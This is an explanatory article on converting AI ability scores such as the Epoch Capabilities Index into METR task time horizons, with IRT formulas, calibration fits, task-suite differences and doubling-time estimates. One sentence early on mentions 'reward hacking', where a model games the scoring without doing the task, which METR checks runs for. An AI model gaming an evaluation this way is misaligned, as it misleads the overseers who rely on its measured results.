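# Converting AI ability scores into predicted task time horizons

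## The two scales and why anyone converts between them

An ability score combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, to place it on a single scale with other models. A time horizon describes a model in terms of human working time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. Converting scores into horizons means working out which task length corresponds to each score.

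For instance, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, an ability score of 2.65. The paper's fitted formula converts that score to about 181 minutes, or three hours of skilled human work. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the time horizon, tested GPT-5 directly and got 138 minutes with one set of tasks and 214 minutes with a larger set, so the converted figure falls between the two.

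People convert mainly because direct measurement is slow. METR has to connect a new model to its tools, tune the setup on a small development set, run the model six times on every task (about a thousand runs in all), and then have several people check suspicious runs for "reward hacking", where the model games the scoring without doing the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this at one to two weeks at least. Publication can take much longer. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added it to its chart eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026. Some notable models have gone even longer without a published horizon. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having none yet.

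Benchmark scores, by contrast, are usually available when a model launches, because developers publish them in the launch documents. The research group Epoch AI combines such scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the ability score that most conversions start from. Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154 on the ECI, and Aigazine, a secondary news site, reported that Epoch's conversion gave the model a time horizon of about 4.9 hours.

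Task suites also have a ceiling, because they can only measure models that fail a fair number of the tasks. By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its *February 2026 progress report* described its newly enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR flagged any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The ECI has no such upper limit, because Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record of 174 in November 2026. For models that outgrow the task suite, a converted horizon may be the only one available, though it is then an extrapolation, which is weaker than an estimate of a horizon that METR could measure but hasn't. Forecasters also project converted horizons into the future. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes this practice,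 arguing that such figures far exceed the length of task that AI completes inside real companies.

The last reason is that ability scores are hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what a score of about 2.6 means. They first suggest measuring scores in jumps between familiar models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. That helps someone who has used all three models, but it doesn't show what a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do, which is why they turned to hours.

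### Ability from right and wrong answers

Ability scores come out of item response theory (IRT), the statistics of inferring a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

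where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises around the difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and −1 into 27%.

On a task with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, an AI model of ability 1 has a 50% chance of success, since θ − b is zero. A model of ability 1.5 has a 73% chance, and a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the chance falls from 88% to 62% for the model of ability 2 and rises from 12% to 38% for a model of ability 0, so success on the task is weak evidence of ability.

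The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate a model's ability from its results. Suppose a model attempts three tasks with difficulties 0, 1 and 2, all with discrimination 2, and solves two of them. When the discriminations are equal, the best estimate of its ability is the value at which the three probabilities of success add up to two, the number of tasks it solved. That value is about 1.55, which gives probabilities of 96%, 75% and 29%. If another model solves two of three tasks with difficulties 1, 2 and 3 and the same discrimination, its estimated ability is about 2.55, one unit higher because its tasks were one unit harder.

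In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so the statistician estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. This works only if the tests overlap. If two groups of models have attempted separate sets of tasks and nothing links them, no amount of data can show whether the first group had easy tasks or strong models. Benchmark stitching makes this link with models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one.

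### How Epoch builds its index

Ho and colleagues needed something that would work on published results, and developers usually publish one average per benchmark, with no record of which questions a model got right. So they applied the same S-curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the AI model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of ability. Scores rise more slowly on a benchmark that mixes trivial tasks with very hard ones, so it can be used to distinguish models over a much wider range.

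The data were 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. A full grid would hold 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. Such gaps are normal in this field and are the reason for stitching benchmarks together. To keep the links between benchmarks strong, the team dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores (least squares), plus a small penalty on large parameter values. This penalty, called regularisation, stops thin data from pushing an estimate to an extreme.

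The conversion assumes that one number can describe an AI model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The resulting error appears in the gaps between predicted and actual scores. The fit had an average R² (the share of variation it accounts for, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires reading images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. This matters when converting to hours of software work, because a model's ability score can come from its results on images or mathematics.

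The scale also has a weakness at the top. Models mostly score low on the newest benchmarks, and low scores fall on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a large change in ability hardly changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their fit therefore overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

Epoch no longer computes the index with the founding paper's least-squares procedure, described above. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a version that combines IRT with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability as well as a best guess. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out a difficulty with this version in November. An S-curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so a perfect score matches no finite ability, and someone has to choose a slightly lower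 figure to replace it.

### Why the units are arbitrary

Suppose a model of ability 2.65 takes a benchmark of difficulty 1.65 and slope 1. The slope times the difference between ability and difficulty is 1, so the predicted score is 73%. Multiplying ability and difficulty by 20 stretches the scale and gives 53 and 33. If the slope is also divided by 20, to 0.05, the slope times the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. Adding 97 to both ability and difficulty then shifts the scale, giving 150 and 130, and leaves the difference and the prediction unchanged.

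The zero point and unit size can be changed for every model and benchmark at once without changing the predicted scores. They therefore can't be determined from benchmark scores, however many there are, and someone has to choose them. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language-understanding benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set water's freezing and boiling points at 0 and 100. Epoch calls the scale arbitrary and says only that it wanted numbers in a convenient range.

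The ratio between two differences is the same on any version of the scale. If one model leads another by 10 points and a third by 5, the first lead is always twice the second. Epoch also treats the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But it warns that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. At launch, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so equal gains in the index multiplied the time horizon rather than adding a fixed number of hours.

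A model's score can also drift without retesting, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together and new results can shift existing scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, and 153 on Epoch AI's page for the model. A one-point shift is harmless in a ranking, but it changes a converted horizon by about 15% if the horizon doubles every 5 points. Epoch also reserves the right to change the anchor values of 130 and 150, which would require refitting every conversion formula written for the old scale.

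### How METR measures a horizon

Hours need no such convention because they already have a fixed zero and unit. METR does have to decide whose hours to count and on what work.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes three seconds. They hired skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, or about fifteen months of full-time work. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. The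 researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that lacked human runs.

The AI model then attempts each task about eight times, working through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds back the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-curve to each model's results:

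P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope β measures how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, a model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.86 has a 65% chance of success at a one-hour task, 35% at a four-hour task and 80% at a 24-minute task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

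This is nearly the IRT formula, except that IRT estimates a task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, whereas METR fixes it in advance as the logarithm of the time humans need. If people can do a task quickly but AI models usually fail it, IRT will rate it as hard, while METR will still count it as short.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the AI runs. METR says AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for people new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, outside contractors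 took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, so "two hours" is closer to a new hire's two hours than to an experienced employee's.

METR has rebuilt its task suite twice, and which version a horizon comes from makes a real difference:

- TH1.0, from March 2025, is the original suite of 170 tasks, 14 of them eight hours or longer.
- TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer.
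- TH2, from November 2026, goes with the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

METR (2026) reported with TH1.1 that it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the human times for the others. It also remeasured 14 models on the new suite. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The gap between these two models grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. The same ability scores for the two models would therefore give a noticeably steeper relation between ability and time horizon with TH1.1 than with TH1.0.

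### Two ways to convert

Ho and colleagues took the AI models that METR had already measured and plotted each one's ability score against the logarithm of its horizon. They fitted a straight line to a random sample of about 60% of these models and used the rest to check it. The line converts a new model's score into a predicted horizon, so GPT-5's score of 2.65 becomes 181 minutes. They used the logarithm because the best ability scores have risen by a roughly constant amount each year while horizons have kept doubling. Each data point is one AI model, so the line's accuracy is limited by the couple of dozen models METR has measured, and it also depends on the task suite METR used.

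The conversion can also start from tasks, without any measured horizons. An IRT fit gives each task a difficulty on the same scale as the models' abilities, and METR's timings show how long the task takes a person. Fitting difficulty against human time across all the tasks then links ability to time. If tasks of difficulty 2 take people about four hours, a model of ability 2 has a 50% horizon of about four hours, because a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) does this for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It allows the relation between difficulty and time to be curved, and finds it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

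This approach has hundreds of data points, compared with a couple of dozen for Ho and colleagues, but it requires a record of which tasks each model solved and human times for those same tasks. The ECI has neither, because it estimates difficulty for whole benchmarks and few benchmarks include human times. SWE-bench Verified does include estimates of how long an engineer would need for each task, and Kwa and colleagues used them to compute a second set of horizons. These horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks.

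## Fitting a line from ability scores to measured horizons

Anyone who starts from the ECI has to convert through models that METR has already measured. Ho and colleagues did this in 2025 and arrived at a short formula:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is the ability score on the paper's own scale, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula gives a straight line, called the conversion line, when you plot the logarithm of the horizon against C. The models used to fit this line are its calibration set.

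The conversion takes five steps: match the models in the two datasets, take the logarithm of each horizon, fit a line to some of the models, check it on the models held back, and convert the result back into minutes. The arithmetic fits in a small spreadsheet, but the choices involved are harder, and a few of them can change a converted horizon by a factor of two.

### Matching the models

Each point on the plot needs an ability score and a measured horizon for the same model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* copies the horizons straight from METR, so both numbers are available from one organisation. (Epoch's short summary there describes a horizon as the longest task a model can complete. That is too loose, because models often fail shorter tasks and sometimes complete longer ones.)

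The first risk is confusing models that share a name. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October. Ho and colleagues score them at 1.81 and 1.97, which the formula converts to 8 and 15 minutes, so using the October score for the June model nearly doubles its predicted horizon. Anthropic confused the two in 2026. Its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, now include an Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds the company's internal benchmarks to Epoch's method. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, reports that the AECI published with Claude Mythos Preview assigned 130 to the October model, whereas Epoch assigns 130 to the June model. Anthropic corrected this in the next card. The error didn't affect predictions from a new line fitted to the AECI scores, because the line's slope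 and starting point adjust to the scale. It would have skewed predictions for anyone who put those scores into a formula fitted on Epoch's scale.

GPT-4 has the same problem. On METR's original task suite, the March 2023 version has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version 8.5 minutes.

Matching the settings a model ran with is harder than matching model names. The paper's score for GPT-5 is for the "high" reasoning setting, and its score for Claude Opus 4 is for a setting with a limited thinking budget. Where a model had several results on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the best one. METR chooses its own settings and runs each model in its own scaffold, so the two numbers in a pair rarely describe exactly the same system. The software around the model can also affect the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models run on the same tasks with its old and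 new evaluation software. On the new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences are probably noise between runs, although METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the old software.

The task suite makes a bigger difference. The table gives METR's horizons for seven models from the paper on the original suite and on the enlarged one.

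| Model | Ability score C | Horizon on TH1.0 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 138 | 214 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 109 | not remeasured |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 86 | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 9.2 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

Least-squares lines through the six models with both measurements have slopes of 3.21 on TH1.0 and 4.16 on TH1.1. For a stronger model with a score of 3.0, the lines predict horizons of about 9 hours and about 20 hours, respectively. These predictions are compatible because they are for different suites, so a converted horizon is hard to interpret without the name of its suite.

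METR had measured 33 models on TH1.0 and remeasured only 14 of them on TH1.1, partly because some of the older models were no longer available. But TH1.1 has more long tasks, so it estimates the horizons of strong models more precisely. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1.0 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. METR uses TH1.0 values wherever TH1.1 has none for its own trend line back to 2019. Doing the same in a conversion line is risky because the models that TH1.1 lacks are mostly weak ones, so TH1.0 would set the bottom of the line and TH1.1 the top.

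### Taking the logarithm, and of which horizon

The second step is to take the natural logarithm of each horizon, so 138 minutes becomes 4.93 and 5.4 minutes becomes 1.69. A straight line fitted to the seven TH1.0 horizons in minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of minus 5 minutes. Fitting in minutes also counts a 20-minute miss the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5, although the miss is much larger relative to GPT-4's horizon. With logarithms, a miss by a factor of two counts the same at any horizon.

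METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success, and either can be used in the fit. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

On METR's S-curve a model reaches 80% success where β(ln h − ln t) equals ln 4, or 1.386, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon × exp(−1.386/β)

where β is the curve's steepness. If β were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon. The two conversion lines would then be parallel, and one fit would serve for both. In practice β varies. tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread about METR's results, gave the figures as METR first announced them: from o3 to GPT-5 the 50% horizon rose from 92 to 137 minutes, or 49%, while the 80% horizon rose from 20 to 25 minutes, or 25%. The same gain in ability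 therefore goes with different gains in the two horizons, and each needs its own line.

The 50% horizon is the less noisy of the two. For GPT-5, the 95% interval that appears in the same thread runs from 1 to 4.5 hours at 50% success and from 8 to 65 minutes at 80%. The upper end is 4.5 times the lower in one case and 8 times in the other. The consultant who worked with the AECI fitted both and found a clear relation each time, but a clearer one at 50%, with an R² above 0.99. (R² that high can come from a small or widely spread calibration set as well as from an accurate line.)

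The consultant included the 80% horizon because someone can check that prediction later. TH1.1 can't measure a 50% horizon of 40 hours, but an 80% horizon is roughly a fifth as long and stays within the suite's range for longer.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried a range of reasonable ways to fit the S-curves and found that most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and often raised the 80% horizons. This happens when a change makes the curves steeper, because the 50% and 80% points then move closer together. The results generally stayed inside METR's published intervals, which are wide, and the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of analysis. But a conversion line still depends on the analysis METR chose. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its fits. tdko reported that the correction cut some recent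 50% horizons by 10% to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 14.5 hours to 12, and raised the 80% horizons a little. A line fitted to 50% horizons downloaded in February is therefore slightly too steep by METR's current numbers, so it helps to record the download date along with the task suite.

### Which models to fit, and how heavily to count them

Ho and colleagues calibrated on all the models, weak and strong, that had both an ability score and a measured horizon. The alternative is to keep only models that were at or near the frontier when they came out, since people want to predict the horizons of their successors.

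Least squares chooses the slope

b = Σ(C − C̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(C − C̄)²

where y is the logarithm of the horizon and the bars mark averages. A model whose score lies far from the average has a large C − C̄, so it has more influence on the slope. Among the seven models in the table, GPT-4o and GPT-4 account for 62% of the sum on the bottom. On TH1.0 the line through all seven has a slope of 3.19. Without those two models the slope falls to 1.64, and the prediction for a model with a score of 3.0 drops from 9 hours to 4.

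I wouldn't read the shallow slope as a discovery about newer models.

The five remaining scores span only 0.43 units, so a modest error in any one horizon changes the line's slope a lot. Including a wide range of models is the best protection against this. The case for fitting only frontier models is that GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon depends on how models handle tasks of a few minutes, which has little bearing on a model that works for hours. The relation between score and horizon may also have changed between generations.

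Weighting the fit is a compromise that keeps every model but counts the stronger ones more. A simple scheme gives the weakest model a weight of 1, the strongest a weight of 2, and the others weights in between according to their scores. On the seven models, this only changes the slope from 3.19 to 3.08. Making a real difference would take much more uneven weights, which would amount to dropping the old models.

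One could also weight by precision, so that models with narrow intervals count for more. This often gives the strongest models less weight, because they tend to have the widest intervals. On TH1.0, the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than eleven times the lower end, compared with about four times for both GPT-5 and GPT-4. With so few models, equal weights are a sensible default, and fitting the line with and without the oldest models shows how much they affect it.

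### Holding models back

Ho and colleagues had data on about 26 models, so their random 60/40 split left roughly 16 to fit and 10 to check. They report an R² of 0.85. For models held back, R² compares the line's squared errors with those of a much cruder method, which is to guess the average log horizon every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

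A line that predicts no better than the average has an R² of 0, and one that predicts worse has a negative R². An ordinary least-squares line can't have a negative R² on the data it was fitted to, but it easily can on new data.

A random split is a mild test because the held-back models are scattered among the fitted ones, so the line mostly has to fill gaps. People use conversion lines for new models that are stronger than any in the calibration set, so a fairer test would hold back the newest models and fit on the rest. Ho and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the trend in ability scores over time, though not on the conversion. They cut the data at the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and the extrapolated trend slightly underestimated scores over the following year. With only ten models to check, R² also depends on which models happen to be held back. Repeating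 the split many times, or predicting each model from all the others, would give a more stable estimate from the same data.

### Does one benchmark do as well?

The index would be unnecessary if a single benchmark predicted horizons equally well, so Ho and colleagues tried each of their 38 benchmarks alone. They replaced C with the logit of the benchmark score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the S-curve, so a score of 73% becomes about 1. This is the same as running their method on one benchmark with its difficulty fixed at 0 and its slope at 1.

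GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the combined score. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to fit a line. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. Six of them had a higher R² than the combined score, but each of those six fits used 13 models or fewer.

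SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench came out negative, meaning that a line based on either predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. This is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, because its software tasks are much like METR's. The reason has to do with the differences between kinds of work.

The comparison favours the combined score, but by less than the R² values of 0.85 and 0.62 suggest. Each benchmark's R² comes from its own small group of models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would score every method on the same held-out models. The combined score has a clearer advantage in coverage. It can be fitted on about twice as many models as the best single benchmarks and still works after any one of them saturates.

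A score that combines several benchmarks should also be steadier than a score from one. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Most benchmarks therefore rank models in roughly the same order, but each has its own peculiarities, and combining them averages some of these out.

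### Converting back to minutes

The last step is to exponentiate the line's output, which gives the horizon in minutes. For GPT-5, with a score of 2.65, the line gives 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, and exp(5.20) is about 181 minutes. METR measured 138 minutes on TH1.0, the suite in use when Ho and colleagues fitted the line, so the converted figure is 31% too high. o3 and Grok 4 both score 2.51, which converts to 108 minutes, while METR measured 94 for o3 and 109 for Grok 4. GPT-4 scores 1.60, which converts to 3.8 minutes, compared with a measured 5.4.

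All four converted figures fall inside METR's intervals, although these are wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5). Some of the four models were probably among the 60% used to fit the line, so the agreement does not amount to four successful predictions. Refitting the line also cannot separate models with the same score. It will always give o3 and Grok 4 the same horizon, although METR's measured horizons for them differ by 15 minutes.

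The prediction errors are larger for Anthropic's models. The line predicts 43 minutes for Claude Opus 4, but METR measured 86. It predicts 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR measured 56. Both models do better on METR's software tasks than expected from their overall ability scores, which matches the pattern Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

On TH1.1, the formula is 15% too low for GPT-5 and 11% too low for o3, and its 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 is close to the measured 3.5. For these three models, the formula matches TH1.1 better than it matches the suite Ho and colleagues used to fit it, even though TH1.1 didn't exist at the time. That's a coincidence, and it doesn't extend to Claude Opus 4, for which the gap is larger on TH1.1.

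The formula also works only with scores from the fit used to derive it. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues refitted their ability scores with the sparse data from before 2023 added, and GPT-5's score fell from 2.65 to 2.61. That lowers its predicted horizon from 181 minutes to 156. Barry's Bayesian version of the index is a bigger change than this refit, so current ECI scores need their own fitted line.

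Because the fit uses the logarithm of the horizon, the converted figure is best read as a median estimate, about as likely to be too high as too low. The average of the possible horizons would be somewhat higher, because those above the median tend to be further from it in minutes than those below.

### Points per doubling

The slope is easier to interpret as the rise in ability that goes with a doubling of the horizon. Adding an amount x to C multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69x), which equals 2 when

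x = ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.188

So each 0.188 units on the paper's scale doubles the horizon. The public index uses different units, but the two models that anchor it both appear in the paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June version) has a raw score of 1.81 and an ECI of 130, and GPT-5 has 2.65 and 150. The gap of 0.84 raw units therefore corresponds to 20 ECI points, which makes one raw unit about 23.8 points and a doubling about 4.5 points. Written for the public index, the formula becomes

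horizon in minutes ≈ 8.2 × 2^((ECI − 130)/4.5)

Epoch AI's own rule of thumb is a doubling for roughly every 5 points, so the two agree about as well as one could expect. But over the 20 points between the anchors, the horizon grows 16-fold at 5 points per doubling and about 22-fold at 4.5. The table's seven models give 5.2 points per doubling on TH1.0, and the six with both measurements give 4.0 on TH1.1. The figure therefore ranges from about 4 to 5, depending on the suite and the models.

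### From points per year to doubling time

The slope also links the growth of ability scores to the growth of time horizons, which researchers measured separately. Ho and colleagues found that the best ability scores rose by about 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At 0.188 units per doubling, the horizon doubles 2.9 times a year, which makes it 7.6 times as long. The doubling time is about 4.1 months, or 5.0 and 3.4 months at the ends of the interval.

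The paper gives a doubling time of around 5 months in the main text but about 4 months in the footnote that calculates it. The footnote's arithmetic is correct. A doubling time of 5 months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of the interval.

The converted trend has a doubling time of 4.1 months, or about 125 days. METR's direct measurements since 2023 give 165 days on TH1.0 and 131 days on TH1.1, so the converted trend is clearly faster than the one METR measured on the suite behind the formula. Part of the gap may come from the slope. With the seven models' slope of 3.19 instead of 3.69, growth of 0.55 units a year gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 144 days.

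Ho and colleagues also fitted a trend with one bend. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with ability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. By the formula, these rates correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. Using only METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and signs of a faster one, around four months, from 2024 on.

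## Anchoring the scale on tasks with known human times

The conversion line that Ho and colleagues fitted runs through AI models that METR has measured. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fit theirs through tasks instead, in four steps:

1. Record whether each AI model passed or failed each task.
2. Fit the two-parameter IRT formula to these results, which gives each task's difficulty b and discrimination a and each AI model's ability θ.
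3. Take the tasks with known human times and fit a straight line from difficulty to the logarithm of human time.
4. Put an AI model's ability θ into the line in place of b. The result is the model's 50% horizon, since θ = b at 50% success.

Nguyen and Fithian call the general approach "capability anchoring" and cite the Lexile Framework as an earlier case from educational testing. The framework places readers and texts on one scale, so a child's reading score indicates which books the child should be able to follow, much as a horizon indicates the length of task a model can handle. Nguyen and Fithian don't think the outside unit has to be time, and they suggest that human time may not be the best choice for robots.

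### Turning results into difficulties

Liu and colleagues pooled five sets of tasks. Only METR's original suite of 170 tasks came with exact human times, so they used it to set the conversion line. The others were SWE-bench Verified (500 software issues from real projects), Cybench (hacking challenges), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, of which they used 38). Each MLE-bench competition counts as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median competitor, and winning a medal. GDPval has no automatic scoring, so Gemini 3 Pro graded all the work, including its own, from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or better counted as a pass.

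Liu and colleagues scored METR's repeated runs of a model on a task as a single pass if at least half succeeded and as a fail otherwise. This usually loses little information, because Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's newer data were all successes or all failures. In the remaining cases, the rule exaggerates differences between success rates. With eight runs, a model with a 65% chance of success on each run is scored as passing about 89% of the time, and a model with a 35% chance about 29% of the time. The fitted success curves are therefore steeper than the real ones, though their 50% points hardly move. This may partly explain why METR's tasks have the highest average discrimination of the benchmarks in the paper, 3.92, compared with 1.10 for GDPval.

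Only 51% of the cells in the table of models and tasks have a result. Liu and colleagues tested how well the method works with missing data by deleting between 10% and 70% of the results, and they consider the results they have sufficient for a stable fit. But the deletion test doesn't fill the original gaps, which follow a pattern. More than a hundred of the entries are coding agents with results only on SWE-bench Verified. Only 14 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have results on METR's tasks, and only six of those have results on any other benchmark.

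Those six models link SWE-bench and METR's tasks on one scale. If they ran with better supporting software on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, the fit would underestimate both the difficulty of the SWE-bench tasks and the ability of every model that has only SWE-bench results.

The small number of models also makes the difficulty of METR's tasks uncertain. For each task, the fit has to estimate both a difficulty and a discrimination from at most 14 passes and fails. The problem is worst for tasks that every model failed. Any difficulty well above the strongest model's ability fits those results about equally well, so the estimate depends on the priors, the assumptions about plausible values that the fit starts from. Liu and colleagues dropped the unsolved tasks from Cybench for this reason. METR's 14 tasks of eight hours or more are also hard to place, because its horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet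 was only 56 minutes. The long end of the conversion line therefore has weaker support than you would expect from the number of tasks.

### From difficulty to hours

The fitted line has the form

ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

and an R² of 0.81 across METR's tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26, so the slope is ln 2.26, or about 0.815. A task two units harder than another takes people about five times as long. Abilities use the same scale, so a model whose ability is one unit higher has a horizon 2.26 times as long, and the horizon doubles with every 0.85 units.

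By this method, the best models released in 2025 have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans about 1 to 2.5 hours, depending on the benchmark, and about two hours when all the tasks are combined. Liu and colleagues took the most able model from each two-month period between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and converted its ability into a horizon. These horizons doubled about every six months.

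These horizons are probably too short for strong models because Liu and colleagues fitted a line that predicts human time from difficulty. That line suits estimating how long an untimed task would take a person. But METR defines a horizon by how often a model succeeds on tasks that take people a given time, such as two hours. This calls for a line that predicts difficulty from human time, which one then inverts to convert ability into time. Nguyen and Fithian describe capability anchoring with the line fitted in this second direction.

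The two lines would be identical if the tasks fell exactly on a line. When the tasks scatter, each line's predictions are pulled towards the average of whatever it predicts. Solving the second line for human time gives a slope of 0.815 divided by R², or 0.815 / 0.81 = 1.01, so each unit of difficulty goes with 2.74 times the human time instead of 2.26. Both lines pass through the average task, and their predictions differ more the further a task is from that average. If the calibration tasks averaged ten minutes, a model that BRIDGE puts at two hours would have a horizon of about 3.6 hours. The doubling time would shrink by the same factor as the slope grows, from six months to about 4.9. Errors in the human times make the second line somewhat too steep, so the best figure could lie between the two.

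### The argument for a straight line

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. They argue that if capability grows exponentially, the log-odds of success, and therefore the ability θ, should rise by a constant amount each year. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so difficulty should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

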